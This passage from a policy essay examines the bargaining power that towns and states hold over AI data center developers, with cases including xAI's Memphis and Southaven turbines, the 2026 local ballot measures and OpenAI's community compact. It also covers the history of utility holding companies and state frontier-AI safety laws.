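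The study measures living standards, not whether the government could regulate the company. It also offers little reassurance to a town with a data center. United Fruit built hospitals because it needed thousands of workers who could go elsewhere. A finished data center needs few workers, so residents can't put pressure on the company by leaving. The company instead needs their permission to build.

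### Counties that live on data center taxes

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's densest cluster of data centers. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that they supplied 31 percent of the revenue the county raises itself, the highest share it found in any locality. To keep its services without that money, the county would have to collect about 45 percent more from everyone else.

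Loudoun County, Virginia, gets most of its data center revenue from a tax on computers, which lose value fast, so the revenue holds up only if owners keep buying new ones. In 2021 the county's receipts came in about $60 million below forecast. A company that dislikes a county's rules can reduce its tax bill there by putting its next generation of chips somewhere else, without closing a building or making a threat.

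In March 2025 Loudoun County's supervisors ended the right to build data centers without a public hearing and a vote. Existing owners lost little, since limits on new buildings make theirs more valuable. The county also depends on an industry rather than one company. With less than 1 percent of the region's data center space vacant, another operator would quickly have taken over any building that came free.

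A small town with a single campus can come to depend on one company for both its budget and some of its utilities, as residents of Pullman, Illinois, depended on the Pullman company for their homes and gas. *Two mayors, one $10 billion AI data center, and a growing divide* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Lacy Lakeview, Texas, a town of 7,500 people, is moving to annex the site of a proposed $10 billion campus. The town could collect up to $50 million a year in taxes, or about $6,700 per resident. Under a nonbinding agreement of December 2025, the developer, Infrakey, could also get long-term rights to run power, water and cooling systems.

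Infrakey also started with a strong bargaining position. Since 2019, Texas cities have generally needed a landowner's consent to annex land, so Lacy Lakeview can tax the campus only if the owner agrees to annexation.

Ross, a town of 200 people with no power to tax, is beside the site. Its residents would hear the machines, but Goldman found that the town has no way to stop or shape the project. Lacy Lakeview, seven miles away, has the power to set conditions, but it is also the government that would lose the money.

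### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Colossus data center in 2024 in a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. Electrolux had received well over $100 million in state and local incentives and closed the plant after less than a decade. Memphis thus had recent experience of paying for a large employer and losing it. In 2025 the city council set aside a quarter of the city property taxes from xAI for neighborhoods within five miles. This compensates the people who live with the pollution, but it also gives them a reason to want the company to stay.

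xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted at least 35 turbines there, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?*, LeFlore (2026) writes for the advocacy group Better Markets that most of the Memphis turbines ran for about a year without air permits. xAI called them temporary and mounted them on wheels. The surrounding area already led Tennessee in emergency room visits for asthma.

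The company then repeated the method across the state line in Southaven, where it assembled the power plant for Colossus 2. Regulators and courts responded very differently:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shelby County Health Department, Tennessee | Issued a permit for 15 turbines at the first Memphis site |
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator | Told xAI that its Southaven turbines would need no permit |
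| April 2026 | NAACP | Sued under the Clean Air Act |
| June 2026 | Justice Department | Asked the court to dismiss the suit |
| October 2026 | Federal appeals court | Refused the department's request to pause the case |
| October 19, 2026 | Federal district court | Let the department join the case but not end it |
| October 30, 2026 | Federal district court | Refused xAI's own request to dismiss |

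Mississippi reasoned that the turbines were mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI this, but held that its view did not bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi adopted (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In her earlier order, she found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the law that lets the government dismiss a citizen's suit on its own, as quoted in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

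Neither order settles whether xAI must pay penalties. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation for a year, the maximum penalty would be about $45 million, or a day and a half of revenue from a 1,000-megawatt data center by Cleanview's estimate. If it counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. That is enough to affect the company's decisions, and far more than the $6.1 million maximum xAI expected to pay over its missing water permits.

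The complaint described at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. By July, Gaffney reports, the site's capacity had grown to about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of the largest power plants in Mississippi. The company got more than half a year of electricity from the site while lawyers argued about whether it needed permission.

Mississippi seems to have been lenient more because it wanted to attract xAI than because it feared losing the company. The regulator took its position before most of the turbines arrived, while the state was trying to attract xAI. In January 2026 the governor announced that the company would invest $20 billion in Southaven. A national civil rights organization and a federal judge, both outsiders to the bargain, pressed the rule against the company.

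### Gifts to host communities

Developers have also begun offering money directly to the places where they want to build. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, collected examples.

| Place | Reported gift |
|---|---|
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million from OpenAI, Oracle and others for a recreation center |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses for teachers from Meta |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million from Compass Datacenters for an animal shelter |
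| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 for every household, offered by NorthPoint Development |

These sums are large for a town but a small part of what a developer spends. The recreation center costs about 0.02 percent of the Saline data center's $43 billion price.

A gift's effect on a town's bargaining power depends on when the money arrives. The company cannot take back Ellis County's animal shelter once the county has it, so the gift gives officials no new reason to fear the company, though they may hope for another. NorthPoint would pay Hazle Township's households only if the township lets it build a data center for Amazon, and some residents have called the offer a bribe. Paying all 4,000 households would cost $40 million, but each voter would see the offer as $10,000 for their household. Payments that continue every year give a company the most power over a town, because the town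 can lose them at any time. The Louisiana bonuses may belong in this group if they came from sales taxes on construction, but in that case they will shrink when the building is finished.

Officials are asking for such gifts too. Hoplamazian writes that Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers. A county that does this gets some benefit, but it may accept a swimming pool in place of a noise limit, because officials can hold a ribbon-cutting for the pool and the limit would cost the developer more.

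In Saline the gift followed a legal fight. The data center stands in Saline Township, a separate and much smaller government than the city that will get the new pool. In September 2025 the township's board refused to rezone the land. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and within weeks the township settled, allowing the project in return for about $14 million, mostly for fire departments and farmland preservation. A threat to leave would not have swayed the board, which did not want the company there, but the lawsuit did because the rural township could not afford the legal bills.

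### The 2026 backlash

Opposition to data centers was growing well before the fall elections. By June, even Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, whose state has aggressively courted them, was calling for tighter oversight and urging lawmakers to reconsider some of the tax incentives.

On November 3, voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that favored them. They had also chosen limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year.

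| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 |
| Imposed six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, a new land use or a term summary for a project | 6 |
| Gave advisory opinions against data centers | 9 |

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury as banning data centers above 25 megawatts. Trapnell counts five outright bans in the state, while Bonatesta counts three. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

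The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how united the country is. Local measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organized or a project has already caused a dispute, so these towns are not typical. Nine of the 40 results were also only advisory. But the statewide Ohio poll points the same way.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. The developer Applied Digital had started building a $3 billion data center near the town in 2025. A town with a project under way has more to lose by discouraging the developer than a town still considering an application, which may help explain the vote. But the measure also covered other industries, so its defeat may have had nothing to do with Applied Digital.

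Some of the measures regulate how a deal gets made without ruling one out. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and sets enforceable community-impact standards. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centers must give the community a financial guarantee to receive certain tax incentives, which is close to the performance bond that Guasch and colleagues recommend for concessions. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a vote on any project costing more than $450 million at the site of its old General Motors plant. The plant closed in 2008, so many of the town's voters have seen what happens when its largest employer leaves.

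More votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centers and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

### OpenAI's National Community Compact

Two days after the election, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a set of promises called the National Community Compact and proposed new laws. OpenAI said it had been working on them before the vote (Moon, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, 2026). This is plausible, because in January it had promised that its data centers would not raise neighbors' electricity prices (Semafor, *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers' energy prices*, 2026), and it was already discussing a separate compact with communities in Ohio. Local opposition had also been blocking projects since 2025, so the promises could be a response to that opposition even if they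 were not a response to the election.

The compact covers only future American campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). It excludes Saline, which is already under construction, and would exclude any future campus that OpenAI rents from another company, which is a common arrangement in the industry. OpenAI promises a local compact at each covered site, with residents involved while the plans can still change.

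Whether anyone can hold the company to a promise depends on what form it takes later:

| OpenAI's promise | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure | The utility and its regulator, once a contract or tariff includes it |
| Give financial assurances before major spending, in case a project shrinks or stops | The utility, once it holds the money or a guarantee |
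| Sign a local compact and report on progress every year | The town, if the compact is a binding contract |
| Publish water and electricity use and independent noise studies | A local government, if it makes this a condition of a permit |
| Avoid nondisclosure agreements with officials, with narrow exceptions | Officials, who can refuse to sign one |

Until then these are one company's public promises, and it would suffer only embarrassment if it dropped them. OpenAI partly agrees, arguing that voluntary commitments need support from federal, state and local rules. It proposes requiring large customers to give utilities financial assurances and letting governments recover tax breaks from developers that fall short. Such laws would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company has a good reason to want them, and they would give nervous towns an alternative to a ban.

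EconoTimes reports that OpenAI will publish noise studies before a campus begins operating, while *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it will publish noise projections before construction. The timing matters because a town that sees the figures before construction can refuse the project or ask for a quieter design. Once the campus is about to open, the town can only ask for repairs, and its budget may already count on the tax revenue.

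OpenAI has put dollar amounts on some of its local promises. For its campus in Effingham County, Georgia, it pledged $80 million in community benefits over the project's life and $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, for college and technical students (as reported in Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*). The campus is planned at 3.2 gigawatts. At Cleanview's rate, it would bring in about $90 million to $105 million a day when fully running, which is more than the total pledged in community benefits. A grant of $4.8 million will pay for free meals for all 14,000 of the county's schoolchildren, about $340 each. Parents will value the meals, and a future county commissioner who wants to fine OpenAI will have to consider who would pay for them after the grant runs out.

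### Whether voters restored the officials' leverage

Towns could legally refuse most data centers before 2026, but their officials often feared losing the taxes to the next town. The votes made refusal believable because officials in Grove City can now truthfully tell a developer that voters will reject a poor offer and that the officials cannot accept it themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling described this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a negotiator who is unable to concede can hold out for better terms.

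Bans on data centers also help the towns that still allow them. Suppose a company would earn $750 million a year after costs in one town and $700 million in the next best. The first town can demand up to $50 million a year before the company would prefer the second. If voters in the second town ban data centers and the best remaining site would earn the company only $500 million, the first town can demand up to $250 million. This effect is probably still small, because 17 full or partial bans leave thousands of places open. A statewide moratorium in Ohio, or several states acting together, would increase what the remaining towns can demand by much more.

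A town that passes a complete ban has nothing to trade. Its residents avoid the noise but give up the tax revenue, and they may prefer that. Requiring voter approval keeps a bargain possible, but developers can then aim their offers at voters, as NorthPoint did in Hazle Township. Local limits can also face lawsuits, like the one in Saline Township, and state legislatures can usually override them.

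The election changed less for places that already host a large data center. None of the measures shut one down, and supervisors in the county most dependent on data center taxes had voted to limit new ones a year and a half earlier. As with the Memphis water plant, the host's best opportunity to bargain comes when the owner wants to expand. In Southaven, local officials could withhold any approvals that SpaceXAI's two additional data centers still need until the existing turbines have their permits, though the company can weaken that threat by generating its own electricity off the grid.

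## Private electric power and the limits of the regulator's reach

A company that generates its own electricity needs one fewer approval from the state. American power companies once outgrew their regulators in a different way. They asked the states to regulate them in the early 1900s, but by 1930 a few groups owned so many utilities in so many states that no single state could supervise them. Congress restored public control only after the stock market crash had helped bankrupt dozens of these groups, and breaking up the rest took until about 1950.

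### The bargain Insull proposed

Samuel Insull ran the Chicago Edison Company and headed the industry's trade association. In a June 1898 speech (reprinted in Bradley, *The Insull Speech of 1898*, 2010), he proposed that each company get the exclusive right to serve a territory and that, in return, public bodies set its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit." Lawyers now call this the regulatory compact. Gifford and Larson, who practice utility law, describe it as an implicit or even imagined bargain in which the utility invests enough to serve everyone in its territory and customers repay what it prudently spent.

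Insull argued that competition made electricity more expensive, because interest was the largest part of its cost. Suppose a network costs $10 million to build and $0.5 million a year to run. A company with a protected territory might borrow the $10 million at 5 percent, so it needs $1 million a year from its customers. If two rivals each build a network, and lenders who fear a price war charge them 8 percent, the two together need $2.1 million a year from the same customers, even if their combined running costs are no higher.

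Insull also wanted to head off city ownership, which was then spreading among waterworks. He warned that if a government ran the electricity supply, voters could reform the service only by throwing out the party in power. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), an essay in favor of public power, concludes that he accepted regulation only because cities were threatening to take over. The historian Forrest McDonald's more admiring *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) presents him as a realist who fought hard for public control. Both can be right, since a realist facing a takeover would prefer regulation.

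Most other electricity executives opposed Insull's idea at first. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin created state commissions in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed.

The bargain works only if the commission can determine the company's actual costs. Payne (2021), in *Private (Utility) Regulators*, argues that American commissions still fail at this, partly because they know far less than the utilities and partly because the industry captures them. In the 1920s the problem was harder, because the people who set a utility's costs were often in another state.

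### Prices that no state could set

The railways had already shown that a business could escape its regulator by crossing a border. In the 1880s the Wabash railway charged $39 to carry a carload of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but $65 for a carload of the same weight from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer. Illinois law forbade charging more for a shorter haul.

In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, decided in October 1886, the U.S. Supreme Court held that only Congress could regulate a journey between states, including the part inside Illinois. Nine years earlier, the Court's opinions in *Munn v. Illinois* and the railway cases decided with it had seemed to let states act until Congress did. Within four months of *Wabash*, Congress filled the gap in regulation by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission.

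The gap in electricity regulation lasted longer. In 1917 Narragansett, of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply a utility in Attleboro, Massachusetts, for 20 years at a fixed rate, delivering the power at the state line. The Attleboro utility then dismantled its own generating plant. After costs rose, Narragansett asked Rhode Island's commission in 1924 to approve a higher price. The commission found that the company was losing money on the contract at the expense of its other customers, and approved the increase.

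In *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's price increase. It reasoned that if Rhode Island could raise the price to protect its own residents, Massachusetts could lower it to protect theirs, so only Congress could set it. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, noting that less than 3 percent of Narragansett's electricity went to Attleboro and that Congress had passed no law on the subject. He would have let the state act until Congress did.

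Narragansett wanted the regulator to rescue it from a bad contract, much as water companies in Latin America later did. But the ruling protected any supplier that wanted no regulator, and Congress did nothing about it for eight years.

At first the ruling left little electricity unregulated. Power plants were small, and nobody could send electricity very far at a reasonable cost, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a Securities and Exchange Commission staff study. The more serious gap in regulation concerned who owned the utilities.

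### How a little capital controlled a great deal

A holding company owns enough voting stock in other companies to control them. Sixteen holding company groups produced 76.4 percent of the electricity generated by private utilities from 1929 to 1932, and the three largest produced 44.5 percent. Their owners put in surprisingly little of their own money. They raised most of the capital by selling bonds and nonvoting stock to the public, and then stacked one holding company on top of another.

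Suppose every company in a group raises 80 percent of its money from bonds and nonvoting stock and 20 percent from voting stock. Half of the voting stock, plus one share, is enough for control.

| Millions of dollars | Assets | Bonds and nonvoting stock | Voting stock | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100 |
| Lower holding company, which owns half the utility's voting stock | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
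| Upper holding company, which owns half the lower one's voting stock | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

A promoter who buys half of the upper company's voting stock controls a $1 billion utility with $1 million, because each layer of companies divides the money needed by ten. Real promoters had similar leverage. In five groups in 1931, according to the SEC, the owners of common stock worth less than 1 percent of the group's assets controlled the whole group.

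Layering also multiplied profits and losses. Suppose the utility earns $60 million a year before paying its investors, and each company pays 5 percent on its bonds and nonvoting stock. The utility pays $40 million on these, leaving $20 million for its voting stock, half of which goes to the lower holding company. After each company has paid its own investors, the promoter's share is $1.3 million, a return of 130 percent a year. If the utility's earnings fall by 20 percent, the lower company has just enough to pay its investors, and the upper one receives nothing and cannot pay its own. If they fall by a third, the lower company fails too, although the utility can still pay everyone it owes.

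Insull built one of the most elaborate groups, with companies operating in 32 states. The Energy Information Administration's *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry* reproduces a description of one chain within it. Insull's interests controlled two investment companies, which together owned 28 percent of the voting stock of Middle West Utilities. Middle West owned 99 percent of a second company, which owned 93 percent of a third, which owned all of a fourth, which owned five electric utilities. The shares along the chain, multiplied together, gave Insull's side only about a sixth of the voting stock in those utilities. That was enough for control because Middle West's other shareholders were unlikely to unite against an owner of 28 percent. Some groups had ten layers of companies.

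Layers of holding companies undermined Insull's own bargain. A state commission set a utility's prices to cover its costs, but the holding company could set some of those costs. It sold its utilities engineering, construction, accounting and management services, in some cases at a profit of 50 percent to over 300 percent of the cost of providing them. If a holding company spent $1 million on engineering and charged the utility $3 million, the utility's expense was $3 million in the commission's view, and customers could end up paying it.

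State commissions were young, and the Supreme Court of the time often struck down economic regulation. Congress later wrote into law its finding that the multistate activities of utility holding companies were "not susceptible of effective control by any State."

Some holding companies coordinated their subsidiaries and ran them more efficiently, as the Energy Information Administration notes, and small-town utilities could gain from shared engineers and easier access to capital. But a commission that could not inspect a group's internal affairs had no reliable way to tell these companies from those that exploited their utilities.

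### How Congress broke up the groups

In 1928, when the companies were still thriving, the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. The inquiry took seven years and filled 101 volumes. It found that the 151 companies it studied had marked up the value of their assets by $1.4 billion. Meanwhile the market crashed, and 53 holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and he fled to Europe to avoid charges of larceny and embezzlement. American officials brought him back for trial, and he was acquitted on every charge, but the public still blamed him for its losses.

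In February 1935 Senator Burton Wheeler and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced a bill to abolish most holding companies. Its opponents called the central provision the "death sentence." The industry campaigned against the bill for five weeks, and utilities urged their shareholders to write to Congress, according to HistoryNet. A Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black found that companies had paid for large numbers of telegrams to Congress and signed some of them with names from a city directory.

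The campaign worked in the House of Representatives, whose version of the bill would have left the groups almost intact under federal supervision. The House, the Senate and President Franklin Roosevelt then compromised, and he signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on August 26, 1935. The Act limited each large interstate group to a single connected system in one region and to businesses that a utility reasonably needs, though some groups could keep additional systems. Holding companies could no longer borrow from their utilities and had to provide services to them at cost. A companion law, the Federal Power Act, closed the *Attleboro* gap by giving a federal commission power over wholesale electricity sales between states.

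After the Act passed, many of the companies refused to register with the SEC and sued. Most registered only in 1938, the year the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement. The Court did not uphold the break-up until 1946. The Energy Information Administration dates the end of most of the work to 1950 and the SEC dates it to 1952, so reorganizing the industry took about 15 years.

The utility groups could resist for a long time, but they could not credibly threaten to cut off the power. A break-up gave a utility's shares to new owners and left the same staff running the same plants. The loss from interrupted service was therefore close to zero, as it was when Pullman sold its houses, so the government could keep insisting on a demand that its opponents hated.

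### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a comparison

Roosevelt also created a public rival. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress set up in 1933, built dams, generated electricity and sold it to towns and cooperatives. It eventually had 32 major dams with a capacity of more than 6,000 megawatts. In 1934 Tupelo, Mississippi, became its first city customer, and households there paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first units they used, while the average American household was paying more than 5 cents.

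Roosevelt called public power a yardstick for judging private rates. A commission that could not trust a private company's accounts could ask why the company's prices were so far above those of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Some private companies nearby cut their rates. Several also sued TVA, and in 1939 the Supreme Court dismissed their case, ruling that they had no legal right to be free of competition. That year TVA bought the main private utility in Tennessee for about $79 million.

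As the private power companies pointed out, comparing their rates with TVA's was unfair. TVA had federal money, paid no federal income tax, and assigned part of the cost of its dams to flood control and shipping. The comparison was still useful to a regulator. If a private company charged 5.5 cents and TVA charged 3, and taxes and cheap capital explained 1 cent of the difference, the company had to account for the other 1.5 cents. Such a comparison gives a state information about a supplier's costs that does not come from the supplier, which helps it judge whether a rule is really too expensive.

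The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) still has lower rates than about four in five of the 100 largest American utilities, according to Phenomenal World. But low prices do not prove that a public owner behaves well in other ways. In 2008 a dike failed at TVA's coal plant in Kingston, Tennessee, and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash and water.

### Whether such a recovery could happen again

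The crash made the government's task much easier. It showed ordinary investors how fragile the groups were, and millions of people who might have defended the companies had lost money in them. It also left the companies with less to spend and fewer allies, and scandal gave the public someone to blame. Even so, the industry persuaded the House to reject the "death sentence" provision, and the SEC quotes a historian who called the fight the most bitter legislative battle of Roosevelt's first term.

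The investigation is the easiest part to repeat, because the Senate ordered it more than a year before the crash. By the time Congress took up the Act, it had seven years of evidence to use, and it passed the Act in less than seven months. A government that starts collecting records only after a scandal would have to legislate without them or risk losing the public's attention while it gathers them.

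Federal control also weakened once people had forgotten the abuses. Congress exempted some independent generators from the Act in 1978 and others in 1992. The repeal of the whole Act took effect on February 8, 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*). The SEC itself had first recommended repeal about 25 years earlier, arguing that other laws now served the Act's purpose. Its argument was reasonable, since federal law by then required much fuller disclosure from every listed company. But the repeal also removed a federal limit on combining utilities with unrelated businesses. The Act might not have stopped an AI company from buying a utility, because it exempted groups whose main business lay elsewhere. The SEC could, however, refuse the exemption if granting it would harm consumers.

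### AI companies that leave the grid

Insull's successors outgrew the state commissions by expanding across state borders. An AI company can stay in one place and still avoid its state commission by using power that never passes through the public grid. The Federal Power Act does not cover power lines whose electricity is "consumed wholly by the transmitter." So if a company owns the power plant, the wires and the data center they serve, neither a state nor a federal commission sets the terms of its supply.

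By early 2026 Cleanview had identified 46 projects to build private power for data centers, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Ninety percent of the projects were announced in 2025, and together they accounted for 30 percent of all planned data center capacity in the United States.

Many of these data centers will not be independent of the grid. Meta's 1,000-megawatt data center project in Ohio includes two private gas plants that total 400 megawatts. In Texas, Meta plans more than 800 small gas generators, totaling 366 megawatts, for another data center of that size. Unless Meta adds more generators, both sites will need another source for about 60 percent of their power at full load, so whoever controls that source will still have some influence over them.

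When a data center leaves the grid, the state loses one of its tools, but the public also becomes less dependent on the company. If an off-grid data center shuts down, its neighbors still have power, and if its owner abandons the project, other customers do not have to pay for the power plant. The state can then bargain more firmly, because it mostly risks losing tax revenue and jobs. Other customers can still pay indirectly. An expert quoted by the Washington Post worried that private plants would push up electricity prices by competing for scarce turbines and engineers.

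Indiana has taken a middle course. *Inside America's First Data Center-Only Utility* (Thorsberg, 2026) describes a generating company that northern Indiana's main electric utility set up to build plants for very large users, so that households would not be liable for them. In 2025 the state's utility commission approved the arrangement and gave up some of its usual review of new plants, but kept its say over the contracts. That November, Amazon signed a contract that the utility expects will save its existing customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

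The arrangement separates the costs and leaves the regulator in place. Its weak point is the end of the contract, because a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. If Amazon leaves after 15, the plant's owner will look for other buyers, most obviously households.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 does not keep companies in the regulated system either, because a signatory can fulfill it by building an off-grid plant. The pledge concerns other customers' bills and does not settle who supervises the plant. A House committee has since advanced a Ratepayer Protection Act. According to Phenomenal World, this shows that the companies now see some regulation as inevitable, as Insull did.

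Companies also use legal structures that a 1920s regulator would recognize. According to Phenomenal World, most large developers build data centers and buy power through special purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that keep the commitments off the parent's balance sheet. Insull's aim was to control a great deal with a little money, which these parents do not need to do. The effect on a regulator can still be similar, because its contract may be with a company that owns almost nothing. If that company stops paying, the state cannot collect from the parent unless it has asked for a guarantee or a deposit in advance.

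### What a grid connection is worth

Some states now set conditions for connecting large users to the grid. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for the study that precedes a connection and to disclose whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. New users of that size must also let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. An Oregon law passed the same year puts users above 20 megawatts in a separate price class and requires contracts of at least ten years. The special tariff in Ohio that more than halved requests for power is a similar measure.

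A state can ask less of a company that can generate its own power. Suppose grid electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour and electricity from the company's own turbines costs $90. A 1,000-megawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so going off-grid would cost about $260 million more a year. If both sources would be ready on the same day, the state can attach conditions costing the company up to that amount. At Cleanview's rate, this is eight to ten days of the site's revenue.

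Timing usually matters more than price. If the company can start its own turbines a year before the grid is ready, waiting would cost it $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue, and it will go off-grid even if the state asks for nothing. If the grid is ready a year before the turbines, the state can ask for far more than $260 million. Turbines are scarce, and developers have turned to substitutes such as the modified jet engines planned for a data center in Wyoming. A state that builds transmission lines and generating capacity ahead of demand therefore gains bargaining power as well as electricity. Texas did this for wind farms after 2005, when it designated zones for new lines and directed $7 billion to them.

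A state can regain leverage over a company that generates its own power if the company later connects to the grid. While Amazon's GW Ranch in Texas runs off-grid, the 2025 law's conditions on grid users will not apply to it. If Amazon later moves the campus to grid service, it will have to meet whatever rules Texas has for large users by then.

Other states are giving up some of their regulatory power over private electricity. In 2025 New Hampshire let companies sell off-grid power without being regulated as utilities, and West Virginia passed a law that encourages private power systems for data centers and prevents counties from applying their zoning and noise rules to these projects. A developer who dislikes Oregon's conditions can use the option of building in these states as leverage.

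Phenomenal World proposes a federal tax of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use, because a company could not avoid it by choosing another state. A 1,000-megawatt site would pay about $130 million a year, a little over 1 percent of revenue by Cleanview's estimate. The tax would cover off-grid plants if Congress applied it to all electricity use and not just purchases from the grid. The essay estimates that the tax would raise nearly $100 billion over ten years. To raise that much, taxed use would have to average about 670 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to 76 sites of 1,000 megawatts running nonstop, so the revenue depends heavily on continued growth in data centers. Congress would also have to pass the tax over the objections of companies that the current administration supports.

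### Permits, fuel and sales to the public

A gas plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid. The permit gives the state the most power before the turbines start, when refusing it would delay the company's electricity supply. After they start, as at Southaven, the company keeps using the electricity while its opponents argue in court.

Enforcement also depends on officials' willingness to act. According to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that xAI was using its Memphis turbines illegally. Yet in June the Justice Department sided with the company in the Southaven case. Air permits also cover only emissions, so an agency that refused one because a company had broken a promise to build a water plant would probably lose in court.

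Fuel is harder to hide or improvise than turbines. A 1,000-megawatt gas plant running nonstop burns roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. Delivering that much as a liquid would take about 200 tanker trucks a day, so in practice the plant needs a pipeline. A state's own regulator oversees pipelines that stay inside the state, while those that cross state lines need a federal certificate. States can still block some interstate pipelines, because federal water law requires their consent to projects that might pollute their rivers. New York used this power to stop the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016, and the developers abandoned the project in 2020.

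States have the least power over fuel where private power plants are most common. Texas, for example, has gas fields, a dense pipeline network and officials who have mostly welcomed the plants. Once a pipeline is running, a state can rarely cut off one customer on its own authority, because the pipeline company has a contract to deliver the gas.

An off-grid plant comes back under ordinary regulation if its owner starts selling power to others. The federal commission regulates wholesale sales in most of the country, and the state does so in most of Texas. A company that sells directly to households usually becomes a utility under state law. But once the plant sells power, the public starts to rely on it. Suppose a plant sends 300 megawatts to a region with 2,000 megawatts of spare capacity. If the owner stops exporting, other plants can cover the loss within minutes. If the region has only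 200 megawatts to spare, losing the exports on a hot evening could cause blackouts, and officials would hesitate to fine the owner. A regulator can prevent this dependence by refusing to count the exports toward the capacity the region needs on its worst day, though the region's customers would then pay for other plants to stand by.

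## What this means for safety demands on AI developers

When a town limits the noise from a data center, the company has to obey or move its machines. A safety rule for an AI model can apply even where the company has no machines. A company can train a model in Mississippi and sell it in Illinois, so the government that makes the rule may host none of the company's power plants and receive little of its tax money.

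### The demands, from cheapest to costliest

By July 2026, three American states had passed safety laws for "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm Steptoe puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

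These duties are light largely because the developer writes the framework itself. The law then requires it to follow that framework, which makes previously voluntary promises legally binding. But a developer that finds one of its own limits too burdensome can relax it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit and will also require a yearly outside audit from January 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Because the law mostly requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a company with a weak framework could pass.

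The developers have also promised audits to the federal government. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety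 commitments* (Duball).

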